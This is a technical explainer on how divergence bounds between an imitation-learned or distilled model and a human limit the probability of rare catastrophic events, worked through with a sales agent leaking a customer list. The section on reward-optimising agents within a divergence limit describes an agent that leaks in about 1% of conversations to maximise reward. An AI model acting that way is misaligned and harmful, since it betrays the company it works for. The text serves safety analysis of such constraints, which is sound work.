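# From closeness to a human to the probability of rare catastrophes: what total variation, KL, Rényi and max-divergence bounds guarantee

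## The question, the notation and a running example

In imitation learning, a program learns to act by predicting what a person would do. The person, called the demonstrator, drives a car or answers customers while a computer records each situation and action. A learning algorithm then fits a model that gives, for any situation, a probability for each action the demonstrator might take. An imitator is a program that acts by sampling from those probabilities. Engineers use imitation learning when the behaviour they want is easier to show than to write down. It also appeals for safety reasons, because people avoid most disasters most of the time, so a faithful copy of a person should too.

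How much safety a faithful copy of a person provides depends on what "faithful" means. No imitator is exact, and statisticians have several measures of the gap between two probability distributions. A gap that is tiny by one measure can be enormous by another. The choice of measure hardly matters for things the person does every day, but it matters a great deal for an action the person would take once in a billion trials.

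### Why a small average error is not enough

Suppose an imitator does what the person would have done in 99 runs out of 100. In the remaining run, it might greet a customer by surname instead of first name, or it might wipe the customer database. The error rate is 1% either way. Recordings of the person do little to distinguish these errors, because an action the person takes with probability one in a billion has only about a one in a thousand chance of appearing in a million recordings.

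In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which presents an imitator that hands decisions back to the human when it is unsure, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) argue that the field's standard way of measuring performance hides this problem. Most theory of imitation learning uses a bounded loss, meaning that each run's loss can be no higher than some ceiling, say 1. Raising the probability of an event from 1% to 2% then adds at most 0.01 to the average loss, and so does raising it from one in a billion to 1%. Cohen and colleagues hold that the first increase should worry us much less, because people put up with one-in-ten mishaps but keep most truly devastating events below even a 1% chance. The rarer an event is under human control, the worse it may be, so they think a sensible loss should have no ceiling as that probability shrinks.

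Suppose people tolerate more harmful accidents proportionally less often, so that probability times harm roughly equals the same constant c for every kind of accident. An accident with human probability p then does harm c/p. If it happens with probability q under the imitator, its expected harm is c·q/p. Going from 1% to 2% doubles the expected harm, and going from one in a billion to 1% multiplies it by ten million. People do not manage risk this precisely, but the calculation shows why the ratio q/p matters as well as the difference q − p.

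Rarity alone does not make an event bad. Any particular page of text that a person types is less likely than one in a billion, and no one minds if an imitator types it more often. The argument is convincing for events that are rare because people take care to avoid them, and Cohen and colleagues present their bound on event probabilities as mainly of interest for "bad" events. Such a bound holds for every event at once, so a designer doesn't need to list the disasters beforehand, as long as the human avoids them.

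### Five measures of closeness

A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in a run. Let P be the probability distribution over trajectories when the human acts throughout, and Q the distribution when the imitator acts instead in the same environment. An event is a set of trajectories. For example, "the customer database is gone" is the set of all trajectories in which that happens. Let A be a rare bad event, with probability p = P(A) under the human and q = Q(A) under the imitator. The question is how large q can be when p is tiny and Q is close to P.

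The log-likelihood ratio of a trajectory x is L(x) = ln(Q(x)/P(x)). It is positive when the imitator is more likely than the human to produce x. All logarithms are natural, so information is measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats).

The two rises in probability that Cohen and colleagues compare make a convenient test. Each case has only two outcomes, A and not-A. In the common case, the probability of A rises from p = 1% to q = 2%. In the rare case, it rises from p = 10⁻⁹ to q = 1%.

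Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. It equals half the sum of |Q(x) − P(x)| over all x. With two outcomes this is |q − p|, which is 0.01 in both cases.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages a log-likelihood ratio, and the result depends on whose behaviour supplies the average. Forward KL is the mean of ln(P/Q) over what the human does:

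KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

An imitator that learns by predicting human actions minimises this quantity, because its average prediction loss equals forward KL plus a term that does not depend on the imitator. In the rare case, outcome A contributes 10⁻⁹ × ln(10⁻⁷), which is almost nothing, and not-A contributes about ln(1/0.99), for a total of 0.01005 nats. A contributes so little because the formula multiplies the log of the ten-million-fold ratio between q and p by the human's tiny probability of A.

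Reverse KL is the mean of ln(Q/P) over what the imitator does:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x)).

The weight on A is now q. The rare case gives 0.01 × ln(10⁷) + 0.99 × ln(0.99), or 0.161 − 0.010 = 0.151 nats, fifteen times the forward figure.

Rényi divergence is a family with a parameter α, the order, which sets how heavily large likelihood ratios count. For α other than 1,

D_α(Q‖P) = (1/(α − 1)) ln Σ Q(x)^α P(x)^(1−α).

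As α approaches 1 from below, the Rényi divergence becomes reverse KL. At α = 2, it is ln(0.01²/10⁻⁹ + 0.99²) in the rare case, or about 11.5 nats. As α grows without limit, it becomes the max-divergence D_∞(Q‖P), which is the maximum of L(x) over all outcomes. In the rare case this is ln(10⁷), or 16.1 nats.

| Measure | Common case: 1% → 2% | Rare case: 10⁻⁹ → 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.010 | 0.010 |
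| Forward KL (nats) | 0.0031 | 0.0101 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | 0.0039 | 0.151 |
| Rényi, order 2 (nats) | 0.0101 | 11.5 |
| Max-divergence (nats) | 0.69 | 16.1 |

The figures rise from reverse KL downwards in both columns because Rényi divergence never decreases as its order grows, as van Erven and Harremoës (2012) prove in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*. An imitator that meets a limit in max-divergence therefore meets the same limit in reverse KL and at every order in between. This ordering does not include forward KL or total variation. The two groups differ most when the human never does A. With p = 0 and q = 1%, total variation and forward KL are about 0.01, while reverse KL, Rényi divergence of order 2 and max-divergence are infinite.

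Van Erven and Harremoës leave out the factor of one half in total variation, so their values are twice the ones here. *Information-Theoretic Applications of the Logarithmic Probability Comparison Bound* (Atar and Merhav, 2014) divides Rényi divergence by a further factor of α. It also explains why Rényi divergence is useful for rare events. The usual way to estimate a very small probability is to find a reference distribution under which the event is common and measure the distance from it in KL divergence. When the event is also rare under the reference distribution, Atar and Merhav use Rényi divergence instead. That is the situation here, because the reference is the human and A is something the human almost never does.

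### Reducing the question to two outcomes

Merging outcomes never increases a divergence (the data-processing inequality). If we merge all the trajectories in A into one outcome and all the others into another, the divergence between the two-outcome distributions (q, 1 − q) and (p, 1 − p) is therefore at most the divergence between Q and P. This lets us relate q to p without comparing the probabilities of individual trajectories, which are too numerous to list in a realistic system.

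The proof takes a few lines. Write r(x) = Q(x)/P(x), and let f be a convex function, one whose graph curves upwards or is straight. Jensen's inequality states that the average of f over a set of values is at least f of their average. Among the trajectories in A, weighted by P, the average of r is q/p. Among the rest it is (1 − q)/(1 − p). Applying Jensen's inequality to each group and adding gives

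Σ P(x) f(r(x)) ≥ p f(q/p) + (1 − p) f((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Setting f(r) = ½|r − 1| turns both sides into total variation, −ln r gives forward KL, and r ln r gives reverse KL. Setting f(r) = r^α, for α above 1, gives the sum inside the Rényi formula, and taking the logarithm preserves the inequality. Max-divergence doesn't require a convex function. If no trajectory has a ratio above M, then summing over A gives q ≤ Mp, and the same holds for not-A. The proof assumes that the human could produce every trajectory the imitator can. If the human can't, reverse KL, max-divergence and Rényi divergence of order above 1 are infinite, so the inequality holds trivially, and it also still holds for total variation and forward KL.

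*Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) derives many bounds from this step. Each is found by putting the known divergence on the left, writing the right-hand side in terms of p and q, and solving for the largest q. No better bound can follow from p and the divergence alone, because some distribution Q reaches the limit exactly. We get Q from the human's distribution by multiplying the probability of every trajectory in A by q/p and that of every other trajectory by (1 − q)/(1 − p). The ratio of Q to the human's distribution is then constant within each group, so Jensen's inequality becomes an equality. A real imitator may be unable to reach the limit, since it controls only its own actions and the environment also affects whether A happens.

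### Splitting on the likelihood ratio

A divergence compresses the whole distribution of L into one number. Sometimes more is known, for instance that L rarely exceeds some level λ when the imitator acts. The truncation inequality turns that knowledge into a bound:

q ≤ e^λ p + Q(L > λ).

We can prove this by splitting A according to whether L exceeds λ. Where L(x) ≤ λ, the definition of L gives Q(x) ≤ e^λ P(x), so the total probability of these trajectories under the imitator is at most e^λ p. The total probability of the other trajectories in A is at most the imitator's probability that L exceeds λ. Adding the two bounds gives the inequality.

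We can choose any level λ. A lower λ makes the factor e^λ smaller but leaves more probability in the tail, which is empty once λ reaches the max-divergence. Suppose p is 10⁻⁹ and L exceeds 7 in one run in a million. Since e⁷ is about 1,100, the bound is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁶, or roughly two in a million. We could not get this bound from the average of L alone, because L can have a small average and still be very large in rare runs.

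Information theorists call this result the strong converse lemma. Polyanskiy and Wu use it in their textbook *Information Theory* (2023) to limit how small the two error probabilities of a statistical test can be at the same time. Liu and colleagues sharpen it by replacing the tail probability with the total excess, which is the sum of Q(x) − e^λ P(x) over the trajectories where that difference is positive. The bound still holds because Q(x) is at most e^λ P(x) plus the excess on every trajectory. The sharper bound depends on how far the ratio exceeds e^λ, not only on how often. If every ratio in the tail is 10% above e^λ, the total excess is one eleventh of the tail probability.

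### The running example

One example from Cohen and colleagues is a sales representative at a software company who emails potential clients, a job in which no one can restart a relationship after a mistake. Let one conversation be one trajectory, and let A be the event that the representative sends the company's customer list to a competitor. The figures here are round and illustrative. The human does this in one conversation in a billion, so p = 10⁻⁹. The closeness budget, which is the maximum distance between the imitator and the human over a whole conversation, is 0.01. The company runs the imitator for a million conversations.

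If the human had handled all million conversations, the expected number of leaks would be 0.001. For the imitator, the expected number is a million times q, whether or not the conversations are independent. At q = 10⁻⁶ the company should expect one leak, and if the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one is 63%. At q = 1% it should expect ten thousand leaks. A useful guarantee has to keep q well below one in a million.

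The budget of 0.01 is a difference in probability for total variation and a quantity in nats for the other four measures, and how strict it is varies widely among them. The imitator with q = 1% from the table is within budget in total variation, exceeds it by half a percent in forward KL, and exceeds it more than a thousandfold in max-divergence.

### From single steps to whole trajectories

All of these bounds concern whole trajectories, while developers usually train and test an imitator one action at a time. A per-step figure has to be summed over the steps before it can enter any of them. The environment drops out of the sum. Provided it responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it, a condition that Cohen and colleagues call fairness, its probabilities are identical in P and Q and cancel in the ratio. What remains is

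L(x) = Σ_t ln( Q(a_t | h_t) / P(a_t | h_t) ),

where a_t is the action at step t and h_t is everything that has happened before it. Averaging this over trajectories yields the chain rule for KL divergence, a standard result in Polyanskiy and Wu's textbook: the divergence of the whole is the sum of the average divergences of the steps. For forward KL the average runs over histories that the human produces, which is what recordings contain. For reverse KL it runs over histories that the imitator produces, and no stock of human recordings can supply those.

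Van Erven and Harremoës show that when steps are independent, the Rényi divergence over the whole trajectory equals the sum of the per-step divergences. When steps are dependent, it is at most the sum of each step's largest divergence over all possible histories. The same is true of max-divergence. Total variation over the whole trajectory is at most the sum of the per-step distances, each averaged over histories.

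If a conversation takes 1,000 actions and the imitator is within 0.01 nats of the human on each, the limits add up to 10 nats for the conversation. Keeping the whole conversation within 0.01 nats requires an average of at most 0.00001 nats per action. Some guarantees weaken faster than in proportion to length. Cohen and colleagues recount a 2010 result of Ross and Bagnell, who considered an imitator with error rate ε per action in the situations that the human gets into. The corresponding limit over an episode of T steps is T²ε in the situations that the imitator gets itself into, because one early mistake can lead it somewhere no human recording covers.

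## An imitator trained to predict the human's next action: additive bounds

Most imitators learn by behaviour cloning, which means training a model to predict recorded human actions. The usual score is the log loss, which is ln(1/p) for each recorded action, where p is the probability the model gave that action. Developers use the same score to train language models to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), so an imitator of the sales representative's emails is a language model trained on those emails.

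The kind of closeness to the human that this training produces guarantees only that q is at most p plus a constant, or very nearly so. The constant depends on how well the training went and does not shrink when p does.

### Total variation distance

Write δ for the total variation distance between imitator and human over a whole conversation. By definition no event differs in probability by more than δ, and A is an event, so

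q ≤ p + δ.

An imitator can reach this limit by moving δ of probability from ordinary conversations to leaking ones, which makes the total variation distance exactly δ. The rescaling of the human's distribution described earlier does this when q = p + δ. If the human never leaks, there is no leaking probability to rescale, but the imitator can put the δ on any leaking conversation.

With δ = 0.01 and p = 10⁻⁹, the limit on q is 1.0000001%, ten million times p. Almost all of this comes from δ, so a human a thousand times more careful would lower the limit by only about 0.0000001 percentage points. To guarantee that q is at most ten times p, the developer needs δ to be at most 9p, or nine in a billion.

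Nobody could confirm a distance that small by reading transcripts. The total variation distance between two batches of n independent conversations is at most nδ, which is 0.09 for ten million conversations and δ = 9 × 10⁻⁹. A judge shown ten million conversations from either the human or the imitator, chosen with equal probability, can therefore identify the source correctly at most 54.5% of the time.

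Total variation is nonetheless the natural target for most work on imitation, because it limits how much reward the imitator can lose. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) considers every reward function whose total over a trajectory lies between 0 and 1. If each state records the whole history, the imitator's largest shortfall against the human over these functions equals the total variation distance. If rewards range over R instead of 1, the shortfall can be Rδ. This is a good guarantee when R is the value of a sale. But if a leak does a billion units of harm, it allows an expected loss of ten million units per conversation at δ = 0.01, while the human's expected loss is one unit.

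### An optimiser that spends the whole allowance

An imitator whose entire δ goes to leaking customer lists seems more plausible once a developer optimises it for a reward. Without that optimisation, the example may look contrived, since there is no particular reason for ordinary training errors to fall on the worst outcome.

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, study agents that pursue a reward while staying close to a base policy. They assume that the reward is imperfect, so that the behaviour which maximises it is bad. In one of their theorems, an agent maximises expected reward within a total variation limit. If this agent gives any action more probability than the base policy does, that action is optimal for the reward, meaning that the agent could take it and still earn the highest expected reward available. The theorem holds even if the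 base policy perfectly copies a trustworthy human.

The proof is an exchange argument, and it is easiest to follow when the agent alone determines the trajectory. Suppose the agent has raised the probability of an action that is not optimal. Then some trajectory that begins with this action is more likely under the agent than under the base policy. Moving a small amount of probability from that trajectory to one made up of optimal actions would increase the agent's expected reward. Removing the probability brings the agent closer to the base policy by that amount, and adding it to the other trajectory moves the agent away by at most the same amount, so the agent stays within its limit. This is impossible if it was already the best agent allowed.

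In a conversation, the customer replies between the agent's actions. The agent must choose its first action before it knows the reply, so it cannot move probability from one complete trajectory to another as freely as the argument assumes. Cohen and colleagues discuss this point only briefly, and the theorem is most secure where the environment adds no randomness.

Suppose that the sales agent's reward is the money it brings in, and that a competitor would pay more for the customer list than any client would pay for software. Leaking the list then maximises the reward. An agent that must stay within 0.01 of a perfect copy of the human does best by leaking in about 1% of conversations, so optimising the reward is enough to produce the worst case. Cohen and colleagues prefer to limit the KL divergence from the agent to the base policy, the reverse KL, because a finite value rules out anything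 that the base policy would never do.

### Forward KL

Behaviour cloning minimises forward KL rather than minimising total variation directly. It minimises the KL for whole sequences even though the model predicts one token at a time, because the log losses of the tokens add up to the log loss of the sequence (Xu, Yuan and Zhan, 2026, *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*).

Let ε be a limit on KL(P‖Q) over a whole conversation. Merging all conversations into "leak" and "no leak" gives

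p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ ε.

Take first a human who never leaks. With p = 0 the first term vanishes and the second becomes ln(1/(1 − q)), so

q ≤ 1 − e^(−ε).

For ε = 0.01 this is 0.995%.

An imitator that usually copies the human but occasionally misbehaves reaches this limit exactly. At the start of each conversation, it randomly chooses either to act exactly as the human would until the conversation ends, with probability e^(−ε), or 99.005%, or to leak the customer list. It therefore produces every conversation the human might have with e^(−ε) times the human's probability, so ln(P/Q) equals ε for all of them, and its average is also ε.

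The same mixture can be built for a human who occasionally leaks. It gives every conversation at least e^(−ε) times the human's probability, so its forward KL is at most ε, and it leaks at least 0.995% of the time. A limit of 0.01 on forward KL therefore cannot guarantee a q below 0.995%, however small p is.

It cannot permit much more than that either. In the two-outcome inequality, p ln(p/q) is never less than p ln p, because q is at most 1. Substituting the smaller quantity and solving for q gives

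q ≤ 1 − exp(−(ε + h(p))/(1 − p)),

where h(p) = p ln(1/p) + (1 − p) ln(1/(1 − p)) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. At p = 10⁻⁹ the entropy is 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ nats, far too little to matter beside 0.01. Going from a human who never leaks to one who leaks once in a billion conversations raises the limit by about two in a hundred million.

The limit hardly depends on p because the human's recordings bear on leaks only through the term with weight p. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) notes that forward KL carries "no explicit penalty for generating outlier samples". Putting probability on outliers still raises the KL, because it leaves less for the human's ordinary conversations. Taking 1% away from those conversations adds about 0.01 nats, whether the 1% goes to leaking the customer list or to a greeting that the human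 would never use.

Ke and colleagues illustrate the asymmetry with a tree in the road. Human drivers pass it on the left half the time and on the right half the time, but the imitator must draw its steering from a bell curve of fixed width. Forward KL heavily penalises a curve that misses either side, so the best fit is centred between the two, and the car often drives into the tree. This imitator fits the human poorly, with a forward KL far above 0.01. The leaking imitator fits almost perfectly, but it too can take actions the human never takes, because forward KL penalises them only lightly.

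### Why the usual conversion gives 7%

Many analyses use Pinsker's inequality to turn a KL guarantee into a total variation guarantee: if KL is at most ε, total variation is at most √(ε/2). Xu and colleagues use it to bound how much reward an imitator can lose. At ε = 0.01, total variation is at most 0.0707, so the additive bound gives q ≤ 7.1%, seven times the limit from the two-outcome inequality.

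Pinsker's inequality must hold for every event, including those with a probability near one half, where forward KL is least sensitive. If the human greets customers by first name in 50% of conversations and an imitator does so in 57%, the forward KL on that event is only 0.0099 nats. Raising the probability of a 50% event by a small amount d produces a forward KL of about 2d² nats, while raising that of a nearly impossible event by d produces about d nats. Because d is much larger than 2d² when d is small, a direct calculation for a rare event gives a tighter limit than Pinsker's inequality does.

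The improvement only lowers the limit from 7% to 1%. Better inequalities cannot lower it further, because the mixture imitator would violate any lower limit.

### Hellinger distance

Recent theory of behaviour cloning states most of its results in Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities. Its square is

H² = Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²,

which runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 2, when they have nothing in common. Merging outcomes cannot increase it. For two outcomes it is (√q − √p)² + (√(1 − q) − √(1 − p))². Dropping the second square leaves |√q − √p| ≤ H, so

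q ≤ (√p + H)² = p + 2H√p + H².

Squared Hellinger distance, H², is at most the forward KL. The forward KL equals −2 Σ P ln √(Q/P), and since ln u ≤ u − 1, this is at least 2 − 2 Σ √(PQ), which is H². Therefore, if the forward KL is at most ε, then q ≤ (√p + √ε)². For ε = 0.01 and p = 10⁻⁹, the bound is 1.0006%, slightly looser than the 0.995% from the direct calculation and much tighter than the 7% from Pinsker's inequality.

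Here is the limit on q for humans of different carefulness when each measure of distance is 0.01.

| Human's probability p | Total variation 0.01 | Forward KL 0.01 | Squared Hellinger 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000% | 0.995% | 1.000% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.000% | 0.995% | 1.001% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.000% | 0.996% | 1.020% |
| 10⁻³ | 1.10% | 1.35% | 1.73% |
| 10⁻² | 2.00% | 3.11% | 4.00% |

In all three columns, the limit settles near 1% once p is well below the budget, and a more careful human doesn't lower it further. The forward KL and Hellinger bounds add an amount that depends on p, so they are not strictly p plus a constant, but the difference is negligible for a one-in-a-billion event.

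### How many recordings the guarantee takes

A developer cannot simply choose a distance of 0.01. It has to come out of training, and how small it gets depends on the number of recordings. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse an algorithm that picks, from a finite class Π of policies, the one with the lowest log loss on n recorded trajectories. If the class contains the human's own policy, then with probability at least 1 − η the chosen imitator satisfies

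H² ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/η)/n,

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class.

This formula does not depend directly on the length of the trajectory. Earlier bounds, such as Ross and Bagnell's, which grows with the square of the length, start from an error rate per action. Foster and colleagues treat log-loss training as estimating the distribution over whole trajectories, so they have no per-action errors to add up. Length can still affect the bound through ln |Π|, which grows in proportion to length if the model uses separate parameters for each step, but need not grow if it uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do.

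Suppose ln(|Π|/η) is a modest 100. Then 20,000 recorded conversations bring H² down to 0.01 and limit q to about 1%. Guaranteeing that q is below one in a million takes 213 million conversations, and guaranteeing that it is within ten times p takes 43 billion. In that many conversations, we would expect the human to leak the list 43 times.

The last figure partly reflects a limit on what the recordings can show. A million recordings with no leak fit a human who leaks once in a million conversations almost as well as one who leaks once in a billion. The human who leaks once in a million would produce such a set of recordings 37% of the time. Log loss on the recordings alone therefore only slightly favours the lower rate. In practice a model's design and its other training data also favour some policies over others, so an imitator may well leak far less often than the theorem allows, but the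 theorem does not guarantee this.

The bound is even weaker for real models because their policy classes are so large. For a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, ln |Π| is about 11 billion, so counting policies directly gives no useful limit for any realistic number of recordings. Foster and colleagues extend their result to infinite classes with a finer way of counting policies, which helps for simple models. For linear policies with d parameters, for example, H² falls roughly as d/n.

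Training minimises forward KL, but a guarantee in forward KL is hard to give because it has no upper bound. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that forward KL becomes infinite when the imitator gives zero probability to something the human might do, which is a problem in many imitation settings. For example, if the imitator gives zero probability to a harmless phrase that the human uses once in a billion conversations, forward KL is infinite, while squared Hellinger distance is only about one in a billion. No feasible set of recordings could rule out such an omission.

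Foster and colleagues also bound the reward an imitator can lose, and for a rare event their result agrees with the simple bound above. When the human always acts the same way in the same situation, the loss is at most 4RH², where R is again the range of total reward. When the human's choices are partly random, the bound has two main parts, one proportional to H times the standard deviation of the human's reward and the other proportional to RH², up to a logarithmic factor. If the reward is 0 when the list leaks and 1 otherwise, its variance under the human is p(1 − p), so the first part is of order H√p and the second is of order H², up to the same logarithmic factor. Expanding (√p + H)² gives p plus terms of these two orders. The H² term dominates until H is about as small as √p, which takes on the order of 1/p recordings or more.

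### When no available model matches the human

Foster and colleagues' formula assumes that the model class contains the human's policy, which can't be relied on for any real class. Rohatgi and colleagues study the case where even the best model in the class differs from the human. They show that log-loss training can then return an imitator whose squared Hellinger distance from the human is larger than the best model's by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of steps T. They also prove a matching upper bound on this factor, provided that no model in the class gives any human action less than 1/W of the probability the human gives it. The bound is on the order of T ln W, with a further dependence on the allowed failure probability that they remove by cross-validation.

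This is a serious loss for rare events. Suppose the best model has a squared Hellinger distance of 0.00001 from the human, which limits q to about one in 100,000. With T = 1,000, and ignoring constants and ln W, training may return an imitator at a squared distance of 0.01, which limits q only to one in 100.

Rohatgi and colleagues also describe a learning method whose error stays within a constant factor of the best model's error for trajectories of any length. It compares each candidate policy with every rival over entire trajectories, and they consider it impractical for large classes. They also prove that any method that fits the model one step at a time must sometimes have an error larger than the best model's by a factor proportional to T. But in the example they use to prove this, the best model's squared distance is 2^(−T), so even the multiplied error is tiny. The example in which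 log-loss training goes wrong does not depend on such tiny distances.

Xu and colleagues reach a more favourable result by measuring everything in forward KL. The imitator's forward KL is then at most a constant times the best model's, plus an error from having finitely many recordings. The constant does not grow with the conversation length T because the chain rule is exact for forward KL, whereas squared Hellinger distance obeys only a looser version of it. The finite-data error does grow in proportion to T, and Xu and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable. With 1,000 actions, ln(|Π|/η) = 100 and models that may underrate any human action by up to G = 5 nats, bringing that error down to 0.01 takes about 50 million conversations, ignoring constant factors.

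They argue that this is the better place for the length to appear, since more recordings reduce the finite-data error but don't help when the model class is too small. The argument is sound, but the best model's own distance may also depend on the length. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, find that reverse KL can exceed squared Hellinger distance by a factor of about the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio. The same holds for forward KL, and under Xu and colleagues' assumption, the logarithm can be as large as T × G. A model that is close in Hellinger distance may therefore be far away in forward KL.

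The assumptions in both analyses bound P/Q, the factor by which the model underestimates the probability of what the human does. Liu and colleagues describe this as requiring every student to cover the teacher. The mixture imitator meets the requirement easily, since it underestimates no probability by more than about 1%. For a leak, however, Q/P is ten million, and neither assumption bounds that ratio. To bound it, training has to penalise the imitator for its own actions, as happens when a teacher's probabilities are used to score a student's outputs.

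## A student scored by its teacher's probabilities: the logarithmic bound

Distillation means training one model, the student, to behave like another, the teacher, usually because the student is smaller and cheaper to run. In one common version, the student writes a response and the developer looks up the probability the teacher would have given each token. Training discourages tokens to which the student gives a higher probability than the teacher does. The training loss, averaged over the student's own responses, is the reverse KL.

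Reverse KL constrains rare events more tightly than forward KL, because it weights the log of the ratio q/p by q instead of p. For a fixed reverse KL, the upper limit on q falls as the human becomes more careful and p shrinks, but only about as fast as 1/ln(1/p). The derivation works for any reference distribution, so P can remain the sales representative until we ask for which teachers we can obtain such a bound.

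### The two-outcome inequality

Let ε be a limit on KL(Q‖P) over a whole conversation. Merging all conversations into "leak" and "no leak" cannot increase the divergence, so

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ ε.

The left-hand side is zero at q = p and rises at an increasing rate as q moves above p, so the limit is the one value of q above p where it equals ε. This value has no elementary formula, but bisection finds it quickly. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) also uses bisection to solve for the second argument of the divergence, which is the forward KL problem in the notation here.

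For p = 10⁻⁹ and ε = 0.01, the search gives q = 0.0795%. At that rate, the leaks contribute 0.0795% × ln(795,000) ≈ 0.0108 nats and the other conversations contribute −0.0008, for a total of 0.0100, which equals ε. The limit for forward KL was 0.995%, about 12 times higher. Over a million conversations, the company should expect up to 795 leaks under the reverse KL bound, compared with up to about 10,000 under the forward KL bound.

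Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, prove that the inequality also holds for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, not only for the probability of an event. The company could therefore score each conversation for harm, from 0 for none to 1 for the loss of the whole customer list. If the human's average score is one in a billion, an imitator within 0.01 nats has an average score of at most 0.079%.

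When an event is rare, its probability can rise by a large factor with only a small KL divergence. *On the Relationship Between Information-Theoretic Privacy Metrics And Probabilistic Information Privacy* (2023) rewrites the left-hand side in terms of the ratio q/p and shows that, for a fixed ratio, it never falls as the event becomes more common. Raising a probability a thousandfold from one in ten thousand to 10% requires a reverse KL of 0.60 nats, while raising it from one in a billion to one in a million requires only 0.0000059 nats. If the teacher leaks in one conversation in a billion, a company that wants fewer than one expected leak in a million conversations therefore needs to keep reverse KL below 5.9 millionths of a nat per conversation, or forward KL below about one millionth. To keep q within ten times p, the limits are 14 billionths for reverse KL and 6.7 billionths for forward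 KL, so the reverse limit is only about twice the forward one, compared with about six times before.

### A closed form, and how loose it is

Many proofs replace the exact inequality with a simpler one. Expanding the logarithms gives

q ln(1/p) + (1 − q) ln(1/(1 − p)) − h(q) ≤ ε,

where h is the coin entropy from the forward KL bound. The second term is never negative, so we can drop it:

q ≤ (ε + h(q))/ln(1/p).

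The entropy of a coin is at most ln 2, or 0.693 nats, so

q ≤ (ε + ln 2)/ln(1/p).

Liu and colleagues use the same step in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, but their divergence is many nats, so an error of 0.693 hardly matters. The error matters a great deal at ε = 0.01, because the true entropy at q = 0.079% is 0.0065 nats and the closed form replaces it with a number a hundred times larger.

| Human's probability p | Exact limit, ε = 0.01 | Closed form, ε = 0.01 | Exact limit, ε = 1 | Closed form, ε = 1 |
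|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.82% | 10.2% | 22% | 25% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.157% | 5.1% | 9.5% | 12.3% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.079% | 3.4% | 5.9% | 8.2% |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.031% | 1.7% | 2.7% | 4.1% |

For the running example, the closed form gives 3.4%, which is 43 times the exact limit and looser than the 0.995% that forward KL guarantees. Comparing the two divergences by their simplest formulas would therefore rank them in the wrong order. Since h(q) increases with q up to one half, we can tighten the bound by putting the 3.4% back into the entropy, which gives 0.76%. Repeating this gives 0.26%, then 0.14%, and the sequence converges to the exact limit of 0.079%.

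A better formula comes from an inequality that Liu and colleagues take from Polyanskiy and Wu's textbook: for any function g, the reverse KL is at least the imitator's average of g minus the log of the human's average of e^g. Let g equal s for a leak and 0 otherwise. Then

s·q ≤ ε + ln(1 + p(e^s − 1)).

Setting s = ln(1/p) recovers the closed form with ln 2. Setting s = ln(ε/p), which requires ε > p, gives q ≤ 2ε/ln(ε/p). In the running example this bound is 0.124%, about 1.5 times the exact limit.

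Quadratic approximations lose nearly all dependence on p when p is small. *Non-Adaptive Cryptanalytic Time-Space Lower Bounds via a Shearer-like Inequality for Permutations* (2025) bounds the left-hand side from below by (q − p)²/(2q), which gives q < 2(p + ε). For ε = 0.01, this bound is about 2% whether the human leaks once in a billion conversations or never.

The table also shows how little a more careful human helps. A human who leaks once in 10¹⁸ conversations does so a billion times less often than the sales representative, yet the exact limit at ε = 0.01 falls only from 0.079% to 0.031%. Cohen and colleagues, in their work on reward-seeking agents, write that a limit on reverse KL keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the base policy. That is true in the sense that 0.079% is small, but it is almost 800,000 times the sales representative's rate, and at a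 budget of 1 nat the limit is 5.9%.

### The price of making a leak certain

As with the other divergences, rescaling the human's distribution reaches the exact limit. Multiplying the human's probability of every leaking conversation by 795,000 and that of every other conversation by 0.9992 gives a valid distribution that leaks in 0.079% of conversations. The log-likelihood ratio is 13.59 for every leak and about −0.0008 for everything else, so its mean is exactly the 0.01 nats allowed.

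The extreme case of this reweighting is a distribution that leaks every time. It keeps only the leaking conversations and divides their probabilities by p, so the log-likelihood ratio is ln(1/p) in all of them, and so is the reverse KL. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) uses this identity as a standard example. When a distribution is conditioned on an event, the KL divergence of the conditioned distribution from the original is the log of one over the event's probability. This is 20.7 nats for the sales representative, 13.8 nats for an event with a chance of one in a million, and 6.9 nats for one with a chance of one in a thousand.

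The factor ln(1/p) also gives a quick estimate of the limit on the leak probability. An imitator could decide at the start of each conversation either to act as the human would or, with probability w, to have one of the human's leaking conversations. Its reverse KL is at most w ln(1/p), so if the reverse KL may be at most ε, w can be ε/ln(1/p). In the running example, this imitator leaks in at least 0.048% of conversations. The exact limit therefore lies between ε/ln(1/p) and (ε + ln 2)/ln(1/p), and it approaches the lower value as p shrinks.

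So few nats can make a rare event certain that the length of a deployment soon matters. The probability of at least one leak in a million conversations is one in a thousand under the human, so 6.9 nats over the whole deployment are enough to make a leak certain. A budget of 0.01 nats per conversation adds up to 10,000 nats over a million independent conversations. If the company instead limited the entire deployment to 0.01 nats, the first row of the table would apply, and the chance of any leak would be at most 0.82%. Each conversation would then have a budget of 10⁻⁸ nats.

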